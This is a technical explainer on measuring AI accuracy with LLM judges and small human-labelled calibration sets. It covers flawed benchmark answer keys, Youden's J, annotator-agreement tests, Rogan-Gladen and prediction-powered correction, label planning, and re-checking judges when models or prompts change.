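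- CMT-Benchmark has 50 expert-written questions on condensed-matter physics. In Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, physicists repaired 29 of the questions or answers and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% with the same grader.
- RuleArena Tax uses a program to calculate its reference answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that the program ignored an instruction not to let one line of the tax form fall below zero. Restoring that rule changed 27 of 300 answers.

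A strong model can help find such errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, which would typically take a leading specialist about a day or less to solve without AI. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the researchers checked with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in each of these cases the model's answer matched the corrected solution. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

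However, checking only the disagreements biases the results, because corrected scores can only go up. The check finds errors in the key that lowered the model's score, but misses questions on which the model and the key are wrong in the same way.

An audit of the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam shows how much the selection of questions for review can affect a score. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They removed 86 of 202 questions as flawed, and the model's score rose from 47% to 79%. The number of correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91, so the increase came from removing questions. Removing a flawed question is reasonable, but a fair audit would also look for flaws among the questions the model had passed.

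### What can people verify when the model knows more?

"Human-verified" can describe several kinds of work, and they offer different protection:

| What people did | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Wrote the answer | The writer made a mistake, as in *TheoPhysEval* |
| Read and approved a model's answer | A convincing argument hid a mistake |
| Reached the same answer without seeing the model's | Both made the same mistake |
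| Approved a rule or formal statement that a program then checks | The rule or statement doesn't match what people meant |

The physicists in *TheoPhysEval* could still recognise their mistakes once they knew from a disagreement where to look. So people can usefully check a model's answers even when the model is better at producing them, at least while they can follow the reasoning. An expert who redoes the disputed step before reading the model's version gives stronger evidence than one who only reads that version and finds nothing wrong. If nobody can follow the reasoning, a label of "correct" reflects only the labellers' trust in the model.

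Programs can take over some of the checking. Chandra and colleagues wanted to avoid errors from an LLM judge, so they asked for numbers instead of formulas, which can take many equivalent forms. For example, one grader that Ansari and colleagues examined gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity. Numerical answers can still be ambiguous. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two problems whose conventions weren't fully specified, and they had to accept more than one answer.

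A formal proof check can replace the answer key. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and so had no key. A system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean. People still chose the problems and wrote the formal statements. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that writing a proof in Lean adds a burden, so a system could find the right argument and still fail the check.

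For a separate set of open problems described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a program first tests each solution, and a mathematician must then confirm it before it counts in the headline results.

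## How does a small labelled set test a judge and correct its scores?

A calibration set, graded by both people and the judge, shows whether the judge is good enough to rely on. It also lets a team correct the judge's pass rate on outputs that nobody has labelled. Both uses treat the human labels as the truth, so labelling mistakes carry over into the results.

### Youden's J

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.30, so its J is 0.25. This is the difference between the share of correct answers it accepts (95%) and the share of incorrect answers it accepts (70%). A judge that accepts every answer has a J of 0, as does one that decides by coin flip.

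Collot and colleagues point out that J is also the fraction of a real difference between two systems that appears in the judge's scores. Suppose the old version of the bot is right 80% of the time and the new version 90%. The judge passes 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 90% of the old version's answers and 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 92.5% of the new version's. The 10-point improvement appears as only 2.5 points, or 10 × J. The shop would have to judge about ten times as many answers to detect the improvement as reliably as with perfect grading.

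Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three random judges, where the goal was to pick the judge that best ranked five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy, which ranks judges exactly as J does, succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 68% for raw accuracy and 62% for F1.

However, J does not account for random noise. In another of their examples, judge A catches 25% of policy violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable responses, while judge B catches only 20% but never raises a false alarm. They prefer A because its J is higher (0.225 against 0.20). But suppose a team wants to distinguish a model with 20% violations from one with 10%. The models' flag rates differ by 2.25 points under A and 2 points under B, but A's false alarms add enough noise that it needs about 50% more responses to detect the difference. J is therefore a good guide for choosing between judges only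 when their J values differ a lot.

The argument for J also assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every system it grades. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows how badly this assumption can fail. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and 20 wrong, and marks a model's answer correct only if it matches its own. A model that gets the same 80 right and 5 more disagrees with the judge on 5 questions, so it scores 95%. A better model that gets the same 80 right and 10 more disagrees on 10, so it scores 90%. The judge therefore ranks the worse model higher.

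Estimates of J from small sets are also imprecise. The shop's J of 0.25 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.20, almost entirely because the set contains only 20 incorrect answers.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

No single value of J makes a judge good enough for every purpose. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead ask whether a judge agrees with a group of human labellers about as well as the group's own members do. Their test needs at least three people to label the same outputs, and usually 50–100 outputs. For verdicts such as "correct" and "incorrect", it works like this:

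1. Leave out one person.
2. For each output, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person left out.
3. Count how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε. If the result is statistically significant, the judge wins against that person.
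5. Repeat this for everyone, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The allowance reflects that a judge costs less than human labellers. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled labellers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

Suppose three of the shop's staff each label 100 answers, and the judge and the first person are each compared with the other two. The judge matches them better on 8 answers, the first person does on 12, and the remaining 80 are ties. Ties count for both, so the judge's rate is 0.88 and the person's is 0.92. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge clearly wins (p ≈ 0.0003). With an allowance of 0.1, 100 answers aren't enough to establish a win (p ≈ 0.09). Calderon and colleagues likewise found that the smaller allowance typically required 100–150 outputs.

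They tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with at least one style of prompt, but none passed on MT-Bench. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed for features involving colour, but the models struggled with shape. A team should therefore test each criterion separately if its judge checks several.

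The basic test can pass a useless judge when wrong answers are rare. If the three staff agree on all 100 answers and mark 10 of them incorrect, a program that accepts every answer matches them on the other 90. Its agreement rate is 0.90, compared with 1.00 for each person, a gap of 0.10. With an allowance of 0.2, the program wins against all three people and passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, and the shop should use it or at least check specificity.

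*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that avoids this problem and doesn't need the same people to label every output. It takes three human labels for each output, replaces one at random with the judge's verdict, and measures how much agreement within the group changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the outputs. By default, the judge passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. The agreement measure corrects for chance, so the program that accepts everything would fail. In the example above, the program's verdicts would cut agreement from 1 to about 0.47.

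Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets, 11 of which didn't meet the requirements of earlier tests. Judges passed in 35% of the 201 judge-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% with each judge's best prompt. The first figure is the safer guide because judges had several chances to pass in the second. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test. The test makes sense only if people agree with each other somewhat, and Omar and colleagues recommend a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.2.

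Passing either test suggests that the judge is a reasonable substitute for one more labeller. The pass rate calculated from its verdicts can still be wrong, because its mistakes may be mostly in one direction.

### Correcting the pass rate

If a team knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, it can work back from the judge's pass rate to the true one. Let θ be the true share of correct outputs, *q*₁ the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share *q*₁ of the correct outputs and 1 − *q*₀ of the incorrect ones, so its pass rate is

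*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

Collecting the terms with θ gives *p* = θ(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) + (1 − *q*₀), and therefore

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and was designed for medical screening tests. The denominator is Youden's J.

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that passes 60% of 2,000 outputs. The formula gives θ = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. We can check this by counting:

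| | Outputs | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 900 |
| Incorrect | 1,000 | 300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) |

The raw pass rate is 10 points too high here, but the same judge's pass rate can also be too low. Lee and colleagues calculate that the judge overestimates accuracy when fewer than 75% of outputs are correct and underestimates it when more are. If 90% were correct, for instance, it would pass only 84%. A team therefore can't correct the pass rate by subtracting a fixed number of points.

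Dividing by J magnifies any error in the pass rate. The shop's judge has a J of 0.25, so every error becomes four times as large. A pass rate of 92.5% corrects to 90%, and 91% corrects to 84%. A pass rate of 96% would correct to 104%, which is impossible, so the pass rate or the estimated error rates must be wrong.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) distinguishes methods that model the judge's error rates, such as Rogan–Gladen, from those that don't. The best-known method of the other kind is prediction-powered inference (PPI). It starts from the share of labelled outputs that people marked correct, and uses the judge to check whether the labelled sample was unusually good or bad:

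estimate = *H* + λ(*P* − *L*).

Here *H* is the human pass rate on the labelled outputs, *L* is the judge's pass rate on the same outputs, and *P* is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled ones. λ is the weight given to the judge's scores.

Suppose people mark 110 of 200 outputs (55%) as correct. The judge passes 63% of those 200 but 60% of the 2,000 unlabelled outputs, so the labelled outputs were probably slightly better than average. Plain PPI sets λ to 1 and subtracts the full 3-point difference from 55%, giving 52%.

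That adjustment is too large because the judge's verdicts are noisy. In our example, when half of all outputs are correct, 75% of the outputs the judge passes are correct, and so are 12.5% of those it rejects. One extra point in its pass rate therefore corresponds to only 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625 of a point in true accuracy. The best λ is slightly lower than this, at about 0.57, because the 2,000 outputs are only a sample. This gives an estimate of 53.3%.

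*PPI++* (2023) introduced this adjustable weight, λ, which is estimated from the data. If the judge is useless, λ is close to 0 and the corrected score relies almost entirely on the human labels. With enough labels, PPI++ is never less precise than using the labels alone, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that PPI++ is more precise whenever the judge's verdicts carry any information about the labels. With very few labels, the estimate of λ is unreliable.

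### Why correction can be worse than using the labels directly

The table compares the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for two judges. Both cases have 2,000 outputs that only the judge has graded and 200 more that people have also labelled. In the first case, 100 of the 200 were correct and 100 were incorrect. The second case uses the shop's 180 correct and 20 incorrect answers.

| Method | Example judge (J = 0.6, half of outputs correct) | Shop's judge (J = 0.25, 90% correct) |
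|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.6 | ±14.7 |
| The 200 labels alone | ±6.9 | ±4.2 |
| Plain PPI | ±6.4 | ±4.8 |
| PPI++ | ±5.6 | ±4.0 |

These margins follow from formulas in Lee and colleagues and in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Each margin is 1.96 times the square root of a variance. With *n* outputs graded only by the judge, *m*₁ labelled outputs that are correct and *m*₀ that are incorrect, the Rogan–Gladen variance is approximately

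[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / J².

For the example judge, this is (0.000120 + 0.000525 + 0.000225) / 0.36 = 0.00242, which gives ±9.6 points.

For *m* labels alone, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/*m* = 0.25/200 = 0.00125, or ±6.9 points. PPI++ reduces it to

θ(1 − θ)/*m* × [1 − ρ² × *n*/(*n* + *m*)],

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. It equals J²θ(1 − θ) / [*p*(1 − *p*)], which is 0.36 × 0.25 / 0.24 = 0.375 for this judge. The variance is then 0.00125 × (1 − 0.375 × 0.909) = 0.00082, or ±5.6 points. Getting the same precision from people alone would take about 303 labels.

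Rogan–Gladen does worse than the labels alone because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the fact that people marked half of the labelled outputs correct, which is direct evidence about θ. Dividing by J then amplifies the uncertainty in the error rates.

Judging more outputs barely narrows the margin of error. The 2,000 verdicts account for only 14% of the variance in the Rogan–Gladen estimate, while the specificity estimate accounts for 60%. With unlimited verdicts, the margin would still be ±8.9 points.

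Chen and colleagues also examine a maximum-likelihood estimate, which models the judge's error rates without this disadvantage. It fits the error rates and θ together, so it uses the human pass rate. Its margin in our example is ±5.6 points, the same as for PPI++. Chen and colleagues also prove that even plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

Plain PPI can still give a less precise estimate than the labels alone, as it does for the shop. With plenty of judged outputs, this happens when the variance of the judge's verdicts is more than twice their covariance with the human labels. For the shop, the variance is 0.069 and twice the covariance is 0.045. The shop's judge disagrees with people so often that using its verdicts at full weight adds more noise than it removes.

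### When Rogan–Gladen is still useful

Estimating accuracy from the labels alone, or with PPI in its usual form, requires the labelled set to be a random sample of the outputs being scored. Calibration sets often aren't, because teams add extra wrong answers to measure specificity better. Suppose 75% of the labelled outputs are correct but only 50% of all outputs are. With the example judge, the labels alone give an estimate of 75% and plain PPI gives 60%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 50%, because it requires only that the judge's error rates be the same in the labelled set as in the outputs being scored. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. This difference between the methods also matters when a team reuses a calibration set on another model or in a later period.

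This protection is lost if the added outputs are easier to judge than ordinary ones. For instance, if staff plant obviously wrong return windows, the judge's specificity will look too high and the correction will be wrong. If the judge's error rates differ between groups, such as short and long responses, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group's scores separately.

If the team set each output's chance of being selected for human labelling in advance, it can instead reweight the labels and then use the judge's verdicts to make the estimate more precise. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends this kind of design. The estimate remains valid even if the judge predicts the human labels poorly.

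### Intervals and the mix of labels

A corrected pass rate needs an interval that reflects uncertainty in both the judge's verdicts and its estimated error rates. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when estimating each error rate, and adjust the pass rate similarly. This keeps the interval sensible when the judge makes no errors on a small labelled set. In our example, the interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

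They tested the interval in simulations with the same judge, 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels. It contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy level they tried. An ordinary interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except near the levels where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials, but they were about 18–27 percentage points wide, too wide to tell similar models apart.

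A team can narrow a Rogan–Gladen interval by choosing how many correct and incorrect outputs to include. For an accurate judge, Lee and colleagues recommend approximately

*m*₀ / *m*₁ = (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)].

Since the error rates aren't known in advance, the method starts with about 10 labelled outputs of each kind, estimates the rates from these, and then divides the rest of the budget.

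In our example, the rule gives 107 incorrect and 93 correct outputs, which hardly changes the margin from that of an even split. If the same judge passed 84% of outputs because 90% were correct, the rule would give 50 incorrect and 150 correct, and the margin would be ±8.0 points instead of ±9.3 with an even split. But a simple random sample would contain about 20 incorrect and 180 correct outputs, giving a margin of ±7.8 points with Rogan–Gladen and only ±4.2 from the labels alone. The rule is therefore mainly useful when a random sample isn't available.

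People also have to read outputs to find enough of each kind. If the team reduces this reading by drawing extra outputs from those the judge rejected, it has to reweight the results.

### When does a corrected judge beat people alone?

Lee and colleagues compare two ways of spending the same number of human labels. A team can use them to calibrate a judge that grades an unlimited number of outputs, or simply report the share that people marked correct. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, Rogan–Gladen can win only if J is above about 0.71, which means that both rates must be above about 0.85. The range of true accuracies where it wins grows as the judge improves:

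| Sensitivity and specificity | J | The corrected judge is more precise when true accuracy is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | Never |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | Between 17% and 83% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Between 6% and 94% |

The judge helps most when about half the outputs are correct, because sampling variation makes human-only estimates least precise there. When nearly all outputs are correct, even a small random sample of human labels gives a fairly precise estimate of accuracy, and the uncertainty in the judge's error rates matters more.

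Whether a judge meets the condition depends on the task as well as the model. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met it, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

This comparison applies to Rogan–Gladen. If the labels are a random sample, a judge that fails the condition can still add some precision through PPI++, as the example judge does.

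### The limit of two

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many labels a judge can save. An unbiased method that uses only pass-or-fail verdicts and labels, without information about the individual questions, can make *n* labels worth at most *n* / (1 − ρ²) labels without the judge, however many verdicts the judge adds. PPI++ reaches this limit when there are enough verdicts. For the example judge, with ρ² = 0.375, each label is worth at most 1.6 labels without the judge. For the shop's judge, the figure is 1.09.

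They then consider a judge that agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. In that case ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

An example shows why high agreement isn't enough. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The value of the judge depends on which mistakes make up the other 10%:

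| The judge's mistakes | ρ² | Each label is worth |
|---|---|---|
| It passes every wrong answer | 0 | 1 label |
| Half are wrong passes, half are wrong rejections | 0.20 | 1.25 labels |
| It catches every wrong answer but rejects some correct ones | 0.44 | 1.8 labels |

Even in the most favourable case, half of the answers the judge rejects are correct. As the accuracy of both the model and the judge approaches 100%, the best case approaches but never reaches 2 labels.

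Dorner and colleagues checked this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. The saving exceeded a factor of two only when strong models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU, and was otherwise often well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving a little, to slightly more than a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the weaker Llama 3 70B.

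The limit doesn't apply if grading is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, a related result in the paper allows a factor of up to four. A reference answer can make grading easier. In the solar-cell test by Han and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 judged answers with and without seeing the computed answer. Its error rates without it imply that each human label, combined with the judge's scores, would be worth at most about 1.4 labels used alone. With it, the maximum rises to roughly 30. A benchmark with a reliable answer key for every question may therefore need very few human labels, while live traffic without a key may need almost as many as it would without a judge.

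### Planning the number of labels

Kim turns the same relationship into a way to plan a study. First, work out *n*\*, the number of labels needed if people did all the grading. Then estimate ρ² from a pilot and choose *N*, the total number of outputs for the judge to grade. Rearranging Kim's formula, the number of outputs that also need a human label is

*n* = *N*(1 − ρ²) / (*N*/*n*\* − ρ²).

In Kim's example, a study would need 200 labels without a judge, and ρ² is 0.7. If the judge grades 2,000 outputs, 65 labels are enough. As the judge grades more outputs (*N*), the number of labels needed falls towards a minimum of *n*\*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

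The saving is smaller with the example judge, whose ρ² is 0.375. For a margin of error of ±5 points when about half the outputs are correct, a team would need 385 labels without a judge. The judge reduces this to 258 if it grades 2,200 outputs and to 243 if it grades 20,000. Since grading nine times as many outputs saves only 15 more labels, improving the judge's verdicts helps more than collecting more of them.

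Labelling more outputs of the kinds the judge grades badly can also help. Kim considers two groups of 500 outputs, with ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 labels without a judge, the plan with the fewest labels uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. Using the same labelling rate in both groups would take about 101. Compared with a single rate, separate rates reduced the number of labels by up to 12.9%, when ρ² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but by barely more than 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. For many teams, a single rate will be good enough.

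A small pilot can easily overestimate ρ², which would lead the team to collect too few labels and end up with a wider margin than it planned. It therefore seems wise to plan with a figure somewhat below the pilot's estimate.

### Why 5,000 verdicts added so little

von Däniken and colleagues tested how much an LLM judge adds to 200 labelled outputs. They used answers by Apertus 8B to the HotpotQA questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their statistical model estimated the judge's errors from the labelled outputs and treated its other verdicts as noisy evidence.

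| Verdicts added to the 200 labels | Width of the 95% interval for correct answers | Width of the 95% interval for generator success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 points | 9.4 points |
| 500 | 11.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 5,000 | 11.5 points | 8.0 points |

Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so we can express these gains as a number of extra labels. For the share of correct answers, 5,000 verdicts narrowed the interval about as much as 35 extra labels would. For generator success, which also depends on whether retrieval worked, they narrowed it about as much as 75 would. The average error of the estimates hardly changed in either case.

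The judge accepted 88% of Apertus's correct answers but also 43% of its wrong ones, so J was 0.45. With about 30% of answers correct, ρ² is only 0.17. The PPI++ formula predicts an interval about 11.4 points wide after 5,000 verdicts, close to the 11.5 that von Däniken and colleagues found with a different method. Another 50,000 verdicts would barely narrow the interval.

The test required an exact match with the reference, so some of the verdicts counted as mistakes may have been correct. Looser matching might have made the judge's verdicts look more informative. The experiment also covers only one judge and one system, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old model. A better judge would save more labels, and a team can estimate how many from ρ² before paying for thousands of verdicts.

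### Grades and panels of judges

Correcting a judge that gives grades takes more labels than correcting one that gives only pass or fail. With six possible grades, a team has to estimate 30 error rates instead of two. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoids extreme grades when scoring 1,000 papers. It gave a "weak accept" to about 312 papers when the true number was 250. With 200 labelled papers, the correction reduced this to about 265 but made the estimates vary more from run to run. Merging rare grades before the correction is a sensible option.

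Combining several judges can also require more labels than a small set provides. Seven judges that each pass or fail an output can produce 128 patterns of verdicts, so 200 labels would provide fewer than two examples per pattern on average. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared methods that learn a separate correction for every pattern with simpler ones, such as a weighted average of the verdicts. On four public datasets, each tested with five different numbers of labels, the simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, 11 of them by a clear margin. Learning a separate correction for every pattern worked better on artificial data in which the right verdict depended on a particular combination of six judges' verdicts, once there were enough labels to cover the patterns.

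A panel also uses up labels before it grades anything. Zhu and colleagues split their labels into three sets, which they use to choose candidate judges, fit the rule that combines them, and decide which combination to use. With only 200 labels, the shop would probably do better to choose one of two or three judges and keep most of the labels for measuring the chosen judge's errors.

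## When must a calibrated judge be checked again?

A calibration set shows how one judge, with one prompt, grades one system's outputs under one set of criteria. If any of these changes, the judge's estimated error rates may no longer hold. But most changes leave some human labels usable, so a team rarely has to relabel everything.

| What changed | Still usable | To redo or collect |
|---|---|---|
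| The judge's model or prompt | The labelled outputs and their human labels | The judge's verdicts on those outputs |
| The model being judged | Reference answers | Human labels on the new model's outputs |
| The kinds of input | Labels on kinds that still occur | Human labels on the new kinds |
| The criteria for "correct" | The outputs, and any labels the change can't affect | The remaining labels, then the judge's verdicts |

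*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) has a similar list and adds the response format, since a judge tested on short code-review summaries may do badly on long incident reports. It also recommends storing the judge's version with every labelled sample, because a provider can replace a model without changing its name.

Judge drift is a change over time in how well a judge's verdicts agree with human labels. It can happen even if the judge stays the same, because the outputs it grades can change.

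### A new judge model or prompt

Replacing the judge is the cheapest change to deal with. The human labels describe the outputs, so the same labels still apply and the new judge only has to grade the same outputs. Suppose the shop's new judge accepts 162 of the 180 correct answers in the calibration set and rejects 14 of the 20 incorrect ones. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.70, compared with 0.95 and 0.30 for the old judge. At $12 per 1,000 judgments, grading all 200 answers costs $2.40.

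A newer model may not be a better or stricter judge, so an upgrade is not a reason to skip the check. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of one model family and successive releases of another. Only one step, from a very small model to a slightly larger one, clearly improved the judge.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The table shows the results for 220 proposals (300 for Mistral), with changes in standard deviations (SD).

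| Replacement | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 SD | 37% | More lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 SD (could be zero) | 39% | Different ranking |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 SD | 59% | 93% of proposals got the same score |

The new Mistral judge was nearly useless for choosing proposals, but this didn't show in its written explanations, which still addressed the specifics of each proposal and listed more flaws in the bad ones. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The same version easily separated good from bad on 48 pieces of code, so teams have to test a new judge on their own kind of material.

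Some of the changes in the top 30% would have happened without a new version. The published figures imply that rerunning the same Mistral version changed about 45% of the selection on average, compared with 59% after the replacement.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on labelled examples, with three questions in this order:

1. Does the new judge give most outputs the same score, or fail to separate good from bad? If so, don't use it.
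2. Has the ranking changed more than it does when the same version runs twice? If so, rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. Has only the general level of the scores moved? If so, adjust the scores.

The categories overlap in practice, since even the Qwen ranking changed more than it did on a rerun. The thresholds were also chosen after some of the data had been seen. The audit was then tried on a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 SD on the 48 labelled examples, and the audit recommended adjusting the scores. On the larger set of proposals, the shift was 0.73 SD. The adjustment usefully reduced the share of proposals that the two models placed on different sides of the cut-off, but only from 33% to 19%.

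*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends matching the mean and spread of the new judge's scores to human scores on a fixed set. This simple adjustment can correct a judge that is generally too lenient, but it can't fix a wrong ranking.

A judge needs the same check when its prompt changes, along with a rerun of the old prompt for comparison. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. Running the same set-up again moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Asking for a verdict without reasoning and dropping several other instructions changed the outcome on a further 28.2% of prompts and lowered the overall score by about 4 points. Without the rerun, a team would attribute all of these changes to the new prompt.

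### A new model being judged

When the shop replaces its bot, the labels on the old bot's answers are still correct, but they may not show how well the judge grades the new bot, which can make different mistakes.

Reusing a judge's earlier calibration in the Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates don't depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when that assumption is false.

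Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on the old bot's answers. Both bots are right half the time, but the new bot's wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge's specificity drops to 0.6.

| | Old bot | New bot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Judge's pass rate | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Corrected with the old bot's error rates | 50% | 58.3% | 8.3 points |

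When the same error rates are used to correct both models' scores, the corrected difference between the models is the difference in their pass rates divided by Youden's J, here 5 / 0.6, or about 8.3. Dividing by J enlarges the difference but can't change its sign, so if the judge favours the wrong model, the correction makes the comparison worse by increasing that model's lead.

Fiedler found a severe case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and its J was 0.094 on Gemma's answers and 0.382 on Qwen's. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

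| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rates | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration set | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a set for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a set for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using a shared calibration set produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. The published numbers match a calibration on Qwen's answers, since −12.7 / 0.382 is about −33. Separate calibration sets removed the false confidence, but J was so close to zero that the Rogan–Gladen interval was useless. PPI++ got the sign right but still exaggerated Gemma's lead. Using PPI++ with a shared set wouldn't help, because Fiedler proves that it becomes Rogan–Gladen once the bias is removed.

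Such a low J is extreme, but sharing a correction also failed on the mathematics questions, where the judge was better. Its J was 0.397 for Gemma and 0.516 for Qwen, a difference small enough to be noise. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When two models are close in accuracy, a small difference in the judge's error rates can change which one appears better.

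Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a calibration set. This requires much of the labelling that sharing would save. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect labelled answers from each bot, the difference between the two J values for the judge in our example would have a margin of error of about ±0.15. A team that has labelled 200 of the new bot's answers can usually just calibrate on them.

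A judge's old error rates may be especially unreliable for better systems. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) had three judges assess code changes by 35 agents on 250 software problems, with the projects' own tests as the reference. The more problems an agent solved, the more often the judges accepted its failed changes. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failed changes, depending on the agent.

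The study included 20 pairs of successive agent versions. Estimating the difference between versions from the judges' raw pass rates gave an average error of 3.8 points. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised that to 19.5 points. The correction divides by J, which was typically only about 0.2 to 0.4 for these judges, so it multiplied any mismatch by roughly 2.5 to 5. It also amplified sampling noise, so changes in the judges' error rates don't explain the whole increase. The judges saw only the problem and the code change, and a judge with a reference solution might have more stable error rates.

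*GAUGE* (2026), which tests judges of customer-service agents and similar systems, also found that the apparent gains from recalibration were limited to the data used for it.

Jiapeng Li favours having both versions attempt the same tasks and labelling both sets of outputs, rather than reusing old error rates. With 80 such tasks, adding the judge's verdicts to the labels narrowed the interval by only 5%, so nearly all the information came from the labels.

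Old human labels can still help place a new model on an existing ranking. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) combines earlier human comparisons of other models with a judge's comparisons of the new one. More judge verdicts make the estimate more precise only up to a point, because they can't reduce the uncertainty in the human scores.

### Correcting errors group by group

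A judge's error rates can differ between models because the models' answers differ in a visible feature, such as length. In that case, grouping the answers by that feature and correcting each group separately should work better than a single correction.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies a group-wise correction to judges that compare two answers and report how confident they are that people would prefer the first. Suppose a judge that reports 80% confidence is right only 65% of the time when the first answer is longer, but more than 80% of the time when it is shorter. A single correction would average the two errors, while a group-wise correction lowers the confidence in the first group and raises it in the second.

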